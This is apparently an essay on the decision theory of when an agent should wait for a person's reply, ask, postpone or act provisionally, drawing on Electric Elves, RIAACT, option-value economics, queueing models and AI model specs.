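If the reply rate is constant, the dispatcher learns nothing from silence. After ten hours without a word, the manager is as likely to reply in the next hour as in the first. Scerri and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for people who move around a building all day. But they point out that an agent may not know whether anyone has read its email, and a long silence makes it more likely that nobody has.

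Suppose there is an 80% chance that the manager has seen the dispatcher's message, in which case the reply comes at a rate of 0.5 per hour. Otherwise it never comes. After t hours of silence, the probability that the manager has seen the message is

0.8e^(−0.5t) / (0.8e^(−0.5t) + 0.2)

The probability that a reply will ever come falls from 80% at the start to 60% after two hours and 17% after six. The hourly reply rate is half this probability, so it falls too. Even with the greater need fixed in one district, the dispatcher should now stop waiting after six hours, when the reply rate has dropped to 2 / 24. This plan is worth 88.8. Waiting without limit would be disastrous, because in one case out of five the dispatcher would lose 2 an hour forever.

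Under drift, a small chance of never getting a reply matters even more. If it were certain that the manager had seen the message, the best cutoff for a stale answer would be 7.4 hours, as in the table. With a 20% chance that the message is lost, the cutoff drops to about 2.5 hours. Silence from a quick replier should therefore worry the asker sooner than silence from a slow one. A read receipt, or any other sign that the person has seen the question, would justify waiting longer.

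The reply rate can also rise. If the manager is in a meeting for the next two hours and usually answers about half an hour after coming out, the reply rate is zero now. Under the stopping rule, the dispatcher would act at once, because another minute of waiting brings nothing. Yet with a fresh answer, waiting is worth about 95. The rule accounts only for the next moment, so it is unreliable when the reply rate is about to rise. The safe method is to calculate the expected utility of every possible cutoff and choose the highest. The rule is a shortcut for cases in which the advantage of waiting only shrinks.

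How often Friday's users replied varied with their location. Scerri and colleagues conclude that an assistant has to change its plan when its user leaves the office, even if nothing about the meeting has changed.

### Postponing the deadline

Friday could also get more time to wait by moving the meeting. In the model, a postponement at time Δ has its own cost, and from then on the wait cost grows as it would have v earlier. If the group moves a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next ten minutes without a decision add only as much wait cost as they would have before the meeting. The second lemma is that a postponement is worthwhile if it lowers the expected wait cost by more than the postponement itself costs.

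This works only if the loss depends on the schedule. If the dispatcher loses 2 an hour because water is rising in a basement, announcing a later visit does not reduce the loss. But if the loss comes from residents staying home to let the crew in, the dispatcher can tell them that the crew will come four hours later than planned, and they can go out in the meantime. We can then compare the dispatcher's best plan with the postponement to the best plan without it, assuming again that the greater need stays in one district.

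| Average reply time | Benefit of a four-hour postponement, before its price |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.0 |
| 4 hours | 5.1 |
| 12 hours | 6.8 |
| 48 hours | 1.9 |

Postponing helps most when the manager's replies are neither very fast nor very slow. If the manager usually replies within an hour, the residents would wait only briefly anyway, so postponing saves little. If the manager usually takes two days, a reply probably won't come in the four extra hours either, and the dispatcher will still have to choose alone. If the residents' annoyance counts as a loss of 3, postponing is worthwhile when the average reply takes between about 1.6 and 30 hours. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their example, where the loss from waiting grows exponentially.

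Drift would reduce the benefit of postponing the appointment for a stale answer, because where the need is greater can still change during the delay. The residents lose nothing during the four hours, but the dispatcher's information still gets older.

According to the third lemma, any number of postponements can be exactly the right number for some combination of reply times, wait costs and decision qualities. The best number is usually low for two reasons. People object more to the third change of time than to the first, and where the wait cost accelerates, each postponement slows its growth, so the next one saves less.

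Together the lemmas imply that no plan is best everywhere. Scerri and colleagues illustrate this with randomly generated cases in which an agent could decide at once or hand the decision to one of up to 25 others, all better at it but slower. When the wait cost grew slowly, the best plan was usually to give the decision to the best judge and leave it there. When it grew fast, the best plan was usually to give the best judge a short time to decide and then take the decision back. At intermediate rates, the best plans were often longer, though usually under eight steps. Overall, about 70% of the best plans handed over the decision more than once.

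### Electric Elves with the new model

The group turned the model into a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which the agent's actions affect what happens next and each step brings a reward or a loss. Each state included features such as the time relative to the meeting, the user's location, and whether the user had replied. A single meeting had about 2,800 states. The agent could ask, wait, postpone, or announce whether its user was coming. A standard algorithm then computed the best action in each state, taking into account everything that might follow.

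Chalupsky and colleagues describe one of the resulting plans. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. It keeps waiting through the starting time, and if the user still has not arrived five minutes after that, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. Postponing lets Friday leave the riskier decision, whether to cancel, to the user.

The rewards were designed to prevent the earlier failures. Wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a large penalty, so Friday would ask before cancelling one. Each postponement carried a penalty that depended on the size of the meeting and the length of the delay, and a fourth postponement was not allowed, so one long postponement was better than many short ones. Users could add their own rules, and some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime.

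Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of the simple plans. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone was worth 14.8, asking with a cutoff 41.9, and waiting without limit −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking with a cutoff was worth 14.6, no more than deciding alone, and waiting without limit was worth about −2 × 10¹⁷.

No meeting can do that much harm. The figure comes from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially and combining that with the small chance of a very long silence. The advice to use a cutoff is sound, because any accelerating harm is a reason not to wait indefinitely, but we can't infer anything about real offices from the size of these losses.

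Their other calculations are easier to believe. They varied the loss from postponing a meeting and counted the states in which Friday would ask. The number was highest at intermediate losses, where neither choice is obvious and the user's answer is most useful. When the loss is small, Friday can risk a wrong decision, and when it is very large, Friday can be confident that it should not postpone. Friday also asked less as the average reply time grew, with a fairly sudden drop at a point that depended on the penalty for contacting the user. The stopping rule would predict this, because asking stops being worthwhile once the reply rate falls below a threshold.

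### What the deployment can show

About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel. In most cases the assistants made at least half of these changes on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the assistants never repeated any of the four serious failures after the new model replaced the decision trees. Their remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

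This is good evidence that assistants with planned cutoffs can run for months without a disaster, but much weaker evidence that the cutoffs were well chosen. Nobody ran the old and new versions side by side, and the new one differed in several ways. It used hand-set losses instead of learned rules, it could look ahead, and it treated postponement as a way to gain time. Any of these might explain why the failures stopped. A fixed five-minute cutoff with a heavy penalty for cancelling might have done nearly as well.

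The users were also unusual because they belonged to one research group, knew how the system worked and had reason to be patient with it. Two of the people whose assistants had failed, Pynadath and Tambe, helped write the paper. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early so that their assistants would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting, so the system may have looked better partly because people adapted to it. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether the decisions were the best possible. In a 2008 retrospective, *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as about when an assistant should act alone.

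The model also treated every reply as correct. When a user asked for a 15-minute delay, the model assumed the user would arrive on time for the rescheduled meeting. The relevant facts were mostly the user's own plans for the next half hour, so the deployment provides little evidence about answers that go out of date.

One direct test of timing comes from the auctions the assistants ran to choose speakers for the group's research meetings, in which they had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Conditions were much the same every time, so under the model a single fixed plan would be enough. Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader up to a cutoff and then chose. On the records of three auctions, the full version had closed with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the short version would have closed with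 26%, 20% and 23% left. Where the reply rate and the harm from waiting hardly vary, a well-chosen fixed cutoff can work almost as well as an elaborate planner.

They also found some support outside the office. In an experiment by Goodrich and others, people operated robots while giving them varying amounts of attention, and the robots with more autonomy lost less performance when their operators neglected them. The 2002 model produces curves of the same general shape when neglect is treated as a low reply rate. Because the results were already known, the comparison checks whether the model can describe such cases more than it tests the model's predictions.

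### Short deadlines and doubtful answers

The Markov decision process divides time into steps, and the plan can change only between them. Coarse steps would be harmless for the dispatcher, since the value of a two-hour cutoff is within about 0.01 of the best cutoff's value. Close to a deadline, however, coarse steps can delay a decision past the last good moment to act, while very fine steps create so many states that the calculation becomes too slow.

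*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) removed the steps by calculating the value of each action as a continuous function of the time left. Its planner was built for a person directing a team of agents in a simulated disaster. In one test, the plan was for the human to decide if more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline, and otherwise for the agents to decide, who were quicker but chose less well on average. A fuller version in 2009 added waits that the planner can break off at any moment. If a slow action can't be interrupted, starting it means risking an overrun. The dispatcher's cutoff has the same benefit, because it makes asking worthwhile even when the manager would be too slow to wait for indefinitely.

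They also dropped the assumption that the human is always right. In earlier disaster simulations, human advice had sometimes made the team do worse. A person in charge of several fire engines may see the whole city but not what each engine is facing. If the agents expect the human's decision to do substantial harm, the planner therefore lets them either carry it out anyway or take time to try to resolve the disagreement, depending on how much time is left.

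The main experiment used six simulated fire engines and a simulated human who had just made a decision that the agents disputed. The agents' objection was useful half the time. The fires would spread out of control after 8.7 seconds. Schurr and colleagues compared their planner with two fixed rules, always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it. They did 50 runs for each of five settings, in which the average time to resolve a dispute ranged from 3 to 12 seconds.

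The planner saved more buildings than either rule in every setting. Its advantage shrank as disputes took longer to resolve, because fewer of them ended in time. When disputes averaged 3 seconds, nearly all would end before the fires spread. In the slowest setting, where they averaged 12 seconds with little variation, only about one in 20 would. The planner's advantage there was small but statistically significant (p = 0.016). Questioning an answer can therefore be worth the time even under severe time pressure. But a program played the human, with decisions and delays that followed the distributions in the model, so the experiment cannot show how real incident commanders would react to being questioned with eight seconds left.

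The chance of a wrong answer also affects the dispatcher's cutoff. If the manager names the right district only 90% of the time, an immediate reply is worth 16 instead of 24. With an average reply time of four hours, the expected benefit of waiting starts at 4 per hour. Without drift, this still exceeds the hourly loss of 2, so the dispatcher should wait without limit. With drift and a stale answer, it is less than the hourly loss of 5.2, so a 10% chance of error is enough that the dispatcher should act at once.

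Once a reply comes, it is worth waiting longer to check an unexpected answer than an expected one, even from the same person. Suppose a second check would show for certain which district needs the crew more, and the greater need stays in the same district. If the reply is "south", which goes against the dispatcher's original belief, the dispatcher is 79% confident in it, and the check is worth 16.5. That justifies up to about eight more hours of delay. If the reply is "north", the dispatcher is 95% confident, and the check is worth 3.6, which justifies less than two hours.

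All these plans need an estimate of how the other person will respond, and the estimates in Electric Elves were rough averages. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe robots and self-driving cars that learn from experience how likely a person is to approve an action, reject it or step in, and use this to choose how much supervision to ask for. Basich and colleagues note that such feedback may arrive late and that handing over control may take an indefinite time, but they leave both out of their model. A system could learn reply times from its records in much the same way. It would have to count questions that nobody answered before the cutoff, because averaging only the replies that arrived would make people look quicker than they are.

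## Acting provisionally while the question is open

In every plan so far, the repair crew has stayed at the depot until the dispatcher made a final choice. But the dispatcher can also send the crew north at once, call the manager, and redirect the crew if the answer is "south". Suppose that the greater need stays in one district and that the manager is always right. Let r be the total loss from redirecting the crew, including the extra driving and the harm done in the south while the crew was elsewhere. The expected utility of this plan is

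0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (100 − r) = 100 − 0.3r

Sending the crew first is better than acting without asking, which is worth 76, if r, the loss from a redirection, is below 80. It is better than waiting two hours for the answer, which is worth 96, if r is below about 13. The dispatcher can accept a redirection that loses three times as much as the wait because waiting loses 4 in every case, while the redirection is needed in only 30% of cases.

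In practice, r grows with the delay. Suppose the extra driving loses 10 and the south loses another 2 for each hour before the answer arrives. If the answer takes two hours, r is 14 and waiting is very slightly better. If it takes four hours, r is 18, and sending the crew first is worth 94.6, while waiting is worth 92. The two plans are equally good if the answer takes a little over two hours.

The figures are still 94.6 and 92 if four hours is only the average reply time and replies come at a constant rate. If the manager never replies, a crew that left at once is already in the district that probably needs it more, while a crew held at the depot loses 2 an hour for as long as the dispatcher waits. The choice of a cutoff therefore matters much less when the dispatcher acts provisionally.

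### How reversible a step is

A step is reversible if undoing it loses nothing. It is partly reversible if undoing it loses something, but less than the correction gains. It is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it loses at least as much as the correction gains. For the dispatcher with a perfectly reliable manager, sending the crew north is partly reversible when r is between 0 and 80. When r is 90, the step is irreversible even though the crew could still drive south, because redirecting the crew would lose at least as much as it gains.

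On this definition, how reversible a step is depends partly on how reliable the answer is. Even if the roads are the same, a less reliable answer gives the dispatcher less reason to turn the crew round. If the manager names the right district only 90% of the time, a dispatcher who hears "south" can be 79% confident that south is right. Redirecting the crew then gains 47 on average, so it is worthwhile only if r is below 47.

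Some steps can be reversed only for a limited time. A traveller waiting for a friend's reply may be able to cancel a hotel booking for free until Friday but lose the full price after that. The booking is reversible if the friend replies by Thursday, so the traveller should plan around the cancellation deadline as well as the date of the trip.

The best provisional choice can be a less likely option that is easier to correct. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the crew is needed in the north. A crew in the north would lose 30 by moving south, but a crew in the south would lose only 5 by moving north, because the main road runs that way. Sending the crew north first is worth 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 91. Sending it south first is worth 100 − 0.7 × 5 = 96.5, even though the dispatcher will probably have to move it. Doctors also choose a first step partly for how well it can be corrected when they start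 with drugs that cover several likely organisms and narrow them later.

Sometimes one step helps under either answer. If the drive to each district takes an hour and the first half hour is on the same road, the crew can wait at the fork. After a two-hour wait, it reaches the right district half an hour sooner than it would from the depot, so waiting at the fork is worth 97 instead of 96. Going all the way north is now better only if r is below 10.

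### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied the opposite case, in which a step cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered how much wild land to develop now and how much later, when nobody can restore developed land and the future value of wild land is uncertain. They found that someone who expects to learn more about that value has a stronger reason to preserve the land for now. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Neither result requires the decision-maker to dislike risk.

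In an invented example, a planner can dam a valley now or leave it wild for ten years and then decide again. The dam is worth 60 in each decade it stands. The wild valley is worth 50 in the first decade. In the second, it will be worth 100 or 10 with equal probability, and the planner will learn which before that decade begins.

- Building the dam now is worth 60 + 60 = 120.
- Leaving the valley wild, with no chance to learn anything, is worth 50 + 60 = 110. The planner would build the dam in the second decade, because 60 is more than the valley's average value of 55.
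- Leaving the valley wild and deciding after the news is worth 50 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 130.

The planner should wait, even though the dam is better than the valley in the first decade and better on average in the second. Comparing only the averages would give the wrong answer, because it leaves out the planner's chance to choose after the news arrives.

The quasi-option value here is 20, the difference between 130 and 110. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. But the chance to learn raises the value of the whole decision by only 10, from 120 to 130, because a planner who could learn nothing would build the dam at once. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the overall decision.

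Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel applied similar reasoning to business in "The Value of Waiting to Invest" (1986). They considered a firm that can build a project at any time but cannot get its money back, while the project's value and cost both fluctuate. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, the firm should wait until the value is about twice the cost, rather than invest as soon as the value exceeds the cost, as the usual rule advised. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty made the idea widely known, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examined how it relates to the earlier work on wild land.

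The case for waiting weakens if the step is partly reversible. Suppose the planner could remove the dam after ten years and restore the valley at a loss of r. Building now, and removing the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 100, would be worth

60 + 0.5 × (100 − r) + 0.5 × 60 = 140 − 0.5r

This is better than waiting if r is below 20. If r is above 40, the planner would never remove the dam, so the problem is the same as if removal were impossible. The dispatcher's choice also depends on the cost of a reversal and the chance of needing one.

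### When waiting closes options

The valley example assumes that the planner can still build the dam ten years later. But options often disappear while someone waits for a reply. The hotel room may go to another guest, and the crew may be called away to an emergency.

Suppose the money for the dam will still be available after ten years with probability q. If it isn't, the valley stays wild whatever it is worth. Waiting is then worth

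50 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × [60q + 10 × (1 − q)] = 105 + 25q

Building at once is still worth 120, so the planner should wait only if q is above 0.6. If q is lower, the planner should build now, despite the uncertainty and even though building can't be undone. Leaving the valley wild has become partly irreversible too, because the planner may lose the chance to build later.

In public policy, both acting and waiting often have irreversible effects. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be as hard to recover as its benefits, and mentions investment in fishing fleets as an example of equipment with a single use. If a government limits catches and later learns that the fish were plentiful, owners may already have scrapped their boats. If it delays and the fish turn out to be scarce, the stock may not recover. Since either mistake may be permanent, the government has to compare how much each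 would lose and how likely each is, rather than decide on irreversibility alone.

Someone waiting for an answer should look for a step that keeps both options open. The traveller can book a room with free cancellation and keep waiting for the friend's reply. Moving a meeting to gain time, as the Electric Elves assistants did, also keeps both options open if the other people can easily move it back. If there is no such step, doing nothing is not necessarily the cautious choice.

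The argument for waiting also depends on the information arriving whether or not the person acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. The dispatcher's question meets this condition because the manager will reply whether or not the crew has left. But if the dispatcher can learn only by sending the crew to look, waiting at the depot brings no information, and a short trip north may be the best way to find out where the crew should be.

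### Moving while undecided

*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) studies a decision-maker who can move before choosing between two rewards, one at each end of a line. The value of one reward is known, and the decision-maker learns the value of the other from noisy observations at fixed times. The decision-maker loses an amount d per unit of time, and moving faster takes more effort. Collecting a reward requires reaching an end and stopping there.

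In one simulation, a decision-maker chooses between a known reward worth 1 and an uncertain reward, with up to three observations. If the estimate of the uncertain reward is 1.90 after the second observation, the decision-maker goes straight to it without waiting for the third. If the estimate is 0.85, the decision-maker starts towards the known reward but puts off the final choice until the third observation. If the estimate is 1.10, the uncertain reward looks slightly better and there is time to reach it, but the decision-maker still does not commit. Delays like this were more common when the two rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting lost little.

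Wang and colleagues also calculate the most that one more observation can add. Suppose the decision-maker has made j observations and the errors in them have a standard deviation of σ. Another observation helps only if it changes which reward looks better. It therefore helps most when the two look equally good, and even then the expected gain is only

σ / √(2π × j × (j + 1))

If σ is 0.5, the second observation can add at most 0.141, the third 0.081 and the ninth 0.024. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations already made.

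They use this to prove a theorem about how many observations could be worth waiting for. Suppose observations come at equal intervals of length τ, so waiting for one loses at least d × τ. Let C be an upper limit on the loss from travelling to whichever reward looks better, from any point on the line. Someone who goes now and ignores later news gets at least the value of the better-looking reward minus C. Someone who waits can expect at most that same value, plus the limit on the gain from one observation, minus d × τ. Waiting therefore cannot be better once

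σ / √(2π × j × (j + 1)) ≤ d × τ − C

The left side keeps shrinking, so once the condition holds, it continues to hold and the decision-maker can ignore all later observations. In Wang and colleagues' example, σ is 0.5, waiting for an observation loses 0.05 and C is about 0.025, so observations after the eighth cannot improve the decision. Eight is an upper limit, and the best plan may well stop earlier.

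The theorem makes the strong assumption that d × τ is larger than C, meaning that waiting for a single observation loses more than the longest journey to a reward does. When the decision-maker simply chooses a speed, as in the paper's example, half the loss from the best crossing comes from time and half from effort. The assumption then holds only if the interval between observations is more than twice as long as the crossing. The example meets this condition because crossing the whole line at the best speed takes about a quarter of the interval.

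Their simulation with estimates of 1.90, 0.85 and 1.10 does not meet this condition, because waiting for the next observation loses about 0.01 while crossing the line loses about 0.08. The theorem therefore applies when observations are infrequent and the options are nearby, where setting out early saves little. When the journey is long compared with the time between observations, the theorem gives no limit on how many observations are worth waiting for. The bound on what one observation can add does not depend on this assumption, and is probably more useful for someone deciding whether to ask for another opinion.

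In a further version, observations become more accurate as the decision-maker gets closer to the uncertain reward. It is then sometimes best to move towards that reward even when the known one looks better, because a closer look might change the choice. A crew might likewise drive north to see the water level for itself. The uncertain reward keeps the same value throughout these simulations, so they do not show how drift would affect such plans.

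### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude language models to behave. It warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and says that "Claude should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." But it also treats excessive caution as having real drawbacks, and states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". It notes that long, multistep tasks raise their own challenges, and says that Anthropic will probably give more detailed guidance on them.

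OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks models to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In one of its examples, an assistant misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file. An assistant acting provisionally could move the files into a new folder, tell the user where they are, and delete nothing until the user replies.

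OpenAI revised this guidance in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new version, models should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities where it can.

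The revision also lets users explicitly override the rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets the change. In terms of expected utility, it is reasonable when the user would bear the loss, because a user who has a backup knows better than the agent how much a deletion matters. It is harder to defend when the side effects fall on other people, whose losses the user may ignore.

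Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that models should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. This matters for provisional action because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a test would treat every step as reversible.

Both companies also treat inaction as a safe default in some situations. The 2025 *Model Spec* told models to "default to inaction" if two of its highest-level principles conflicted. Askell and colleagues want Claude to stop when Anthropic genuinely asks it to, partly because the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism and partly because this "null action" will rarely do harm. These rules cover much narrower situations than an ordinary pending question, and pausing in other situations can do more harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new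 system may leave both copies unusable until somebody replies.

An agent told to ask for clarification still has to decide what to do until the answer comes. It could state its assumption and carry on with steps that are easy to undo.

### The pressure to keep provisional work

The main objection to provisional action is that people who have started something tend to keep going. Once a crew has unloaded its pumps in the north, the dispatcher may look for reasons to leave the crew there.

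Some of this reluctance is justified. If redirecting the crew loses r whichever district needs it more, the dispatcher should do so only if the probability of south is above

0.5 + r / 160

When r is 16, the dispatcher needs to be at least 60% confident in south to move the crew there from the north. If the crew had stayed at the depot, 50% would be enough. A dispatcher who is 55% confident in south should therefore leave the crew in the north, although it would have been better to send it south in the first place.

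The same thing happens in Wang and colleagues' simulations, where the decision-maker is a calculation, so pride can't be the explanation. In one case it moves towards the known reward, worth 1, and then raises its estimate of the uncertain reward to 1.01. Turning back would lose more than the extra 0.01, so it carries on. This is a disadvantage of moving early, but the plan already accounts for it.

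However, redirection looks worse than it is if r includes the hours the crew has already spent in the north, or if the embarrassment of changing the plan gets too much weight.

The benefit of provisional action is fairly sensitive to this mistake when the wait is short. Suppose again that r is 10, plus 2 for each hour before the answer, and that the dispatcher sometimes leaves the crew in the north after being correctly told "south".

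| Time until the answer | Value of waiting | Value of sending the crew first | Share of failed redirections that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 94 | 95.2 | 6% |
| 4 hours | 92 | 94.6 | 14% |
| 8 hours | 84 | 92.2 | 51% |

The plan is worthwhile with a three-hour delay only if the dispatcher follows through on nearly every redirection, but with an eight-hour delay it is better than waiting even if the dispatcher fails almost half the time. The objection is therefore strong when starting work would only avoid a short wait, and much weaker when the answer will take most of a day.

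The dispatcher can reduce the pressure by deciding in advance what answer would bring the crew back, and by telling the crew that it may have to move. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. A manager who reads "The crew is already in the north, is that all right?" may say yes to avoid the trouble of changing the plan. If the dispatcher asks "Which district needs the crew more?", the manager only has to say what they know, and the dispatcher can then weigh the answer against the loss from moving the crew.

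None of this helps if the estimate of r is badly wrong. An agent may not realise how much of its work depends on the missing answer, as with the quarterly report described earlier, so it should start with the parts it would keep under either answer.

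## When many questions wait for the same person

In the earlier sections, a single dispatcher's question did not affect how quickly the manager replied. When several people or agents rely on the same manager, each question lengthens the wait for the others.

Suppose many dispatchers share a manager who needs half an hour on average to answer a question. Each has the original payoffs, the greater need stays in one district, and the manager is always right. An answer is therefore worth 24 to each dispatcher, and each hour of delay loses 2. In the simplest queueing model, questions arrive at random at an average of λ per hour, and the manager takes them in order and finishes them at a constant rate. The average delay in hours, including the time spent answering, is then

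1 / (2 − λ)

| Questions per hour | Average delay | Net gain to each asker | Loss to the others from one more question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 22 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 hours | 20 | 12 |
| 1.8 | 5 hours | 14 | 90 |
| 1.9 | 10 hours | 4 | 380 |

The last column, 2λ / (2 − λ)², is the rate at which the total loss from waiting grows with λ, minus the new asker's own share. At 1.8 questions an hour, a dispatcher who considers only their own wait will still ask, because they gain 14 even though the others lose 90. If all the dispatchers do this, they will add questions until the average delay reaches 12 hours and nobody gains anything by asking. Their combined gain is highest at about 1.6 questions an hour, which leaves the manager idle a fifth of the time.

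Congestion also makes answers older. By the earlier calculations, a dispatcher facing drift and a stale answer should act at once if replies take five hours on average. A manager is therefore not worth asking when questions arrive at 1.8 an hour, though everyone would consult the same manager at one an hour.

The delay depends on how much the manager's answering times vary, as well as on their average. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models tasks waiting for human attention, finds that help from AI can shorten the average task but make very long ones more common, because some errors come back as rework. Suppose 19 questions in 20 now take the manager 15 minutes and the twentieth takes four hours. The average answering time falls from 30 minutes to 26, but if 1.5 questions arrive per hour, the average delay rises from 2 hours to 2.3, because everyone behind a long question has to wait for it.

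### Searching, working or asking

An agent can shorten the queue by finding the answer itself. Wang and colleagues, who described the procurement manager with several purchasing agents, work out when it should try. An agent finishes its task once it has done the steps that don't depend on the missing requirement and has obtained the requirement from either existing records or the person.

The model divides time into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work, or wait. It can also submit a question, and then carry on working or searching while the question is pending. The person is available in any period with probability a, and then answers at most one question. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimize the total of four costs:

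- w for each period in which a task is unfinished, which is the model's wait cost and is higher for urgent tasks;
- c for each search;
- κ for each question submitted, because the notification interrupts the person;
- η for each answer, which takes up the person's time.

An agent that finds the requirement before the person gets to its question withdraws the question, and saves η but not κ.

The agent does not know whether the records contain the requirement. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. By Bayes's rule, after k failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

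q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the fourth 8% and the sixth 2%. Each failure makes it less likely that the requirement is in the records, just as each hour of silence made it less likely that the manager had seen the dispatcher's message.

### When one agent should ask

Consider first an agent that has finished its independent work and has the person to itself. If its question is pending and the person is away, it should search again only if

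q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

When a search succeeds, the person doesn't have to answer and the agent avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. With the chances above and w = 1, η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failed searches.

A second threshold determines how many searches the agent should make before it asks. This one depends on κ, which the agent can still avoid by not asking. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if κ is at most 1.5, after one failure if κ is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. So if an interruption is a minor burden, the agent should ask first and search while it waits, but if it is a major one, the agent should keep searching past the point at which it would give up if the question were already pending.

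An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than an agent with none. Suppose a single search settles whether the requirement is in the records, there is a 50% chance that it is, the person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and the other three costs are 1. An agent with no work left has an expected cost of 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first. With one unit of work left, the expected cost is 3.60 if it searches first and 3.55 if it asks first, because the agent can work while the person answers, whereas a search takes up time that the work needs. Asking first also raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

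Asking first is the better plan only because the agent can withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, asking first would cost 4, so it would search first. The option to withdraw lowers the cost by 0.05 in this case, but it also makes the person answer more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent or its interface works. In a wider set of cases with repeated searches, withdrawal increased the expected number of answers in only 19 to 40% of settings, while an extra unit of work did so in at least 88%. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting.

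### Which question to answer first

With several agents, the controller also has to choose the order in which the person answers their questions. Wang and colleagues prove that no method can always find the right order by scoring each question on its own task alone, such as by urgency, and answering the highest first.

In their example, the person is always available and one search settles whether the records have the answer. Task A loses 4 each period and has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Task B loses 1 and has a 10% chance. With only these two waiting, the person should answer A while B's agent searches, for an expected loss of 6.10 instead of 6.135. Now add task C, which loses 0.5 and which only the person can settle. The person should then answer B first, for an expected loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65, although A and B haven't changed. A's search will probably succeed,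 which frees the person to answer C in the next period. If the person answered A first, both B and C would probably still be waiting. So no score that depends only on the task itself can rank A and B correctly in both cases.

Finding the best plan for all the tasks together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. Their price of shared attention for a pair is

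price = cost of the two tasks sharing one person − cost if each had its own person

If only the person can settle either of two tasks and no other work remains, having both wait for the same person adds a loss equal to the smaller of the two values of w, divided by a. For example, if the tasks lose 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2. With more than two such tasks, the total loss from congestion is exactly the sum of the added losses for all pairs, because each task waits an extra 1/a periods for every more urgent one. The person should then answer the most urgent question first.

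In other cases, the sum is an approximation. The pairwise policy estimates future cost by adding the cost of each task alone to the pairwise costs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest total of immediate and expected future cost, then recalculates once the outcome is known.

### How well the pairwise policy works

The policy is optimal when at most two requirements are missing. When no search can still succeed, it is within a factor of two of the optimum. When searches can still succeed, Wang and colleagues can check how far the policy is from the optimum in a particular case, but they have no general limit on that gap.

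Checking tasks in pairs can miss a bottleneck that involves more of them. Suppose 12 agents each need an answer within their remaining nine periods of work, and the person is always available. The person can answer any two of them in time, so every price is zero, but nine periods are not enough for 12 answers. If the policy put off questions whenever asking now and asking later looked equally good, it would wait too long, and the cost would be 163 instead of 114. Wang and colleagues therefore make it favor plans in which the person answers a question, which is optimal in this example.

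They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and at worst 1.87% above. They compared it with three standard rules:

| Rule | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask about the most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 30.6% |
| Finish the independent work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |

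Most of this saving comes from planning each task well, and the prices add little. An otherwise identical policy without prices had an average cost only 1.24% above the optimum, though the gap reached 21% in the worst case. The prices matter more when more agents share the person, reducing the cost by 2.3% with four tasks and by 12.1% with 48. The policy also depends on a good estimate of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues set that estimate 0.2 too low, the version without prices did slightly better than the one with them.

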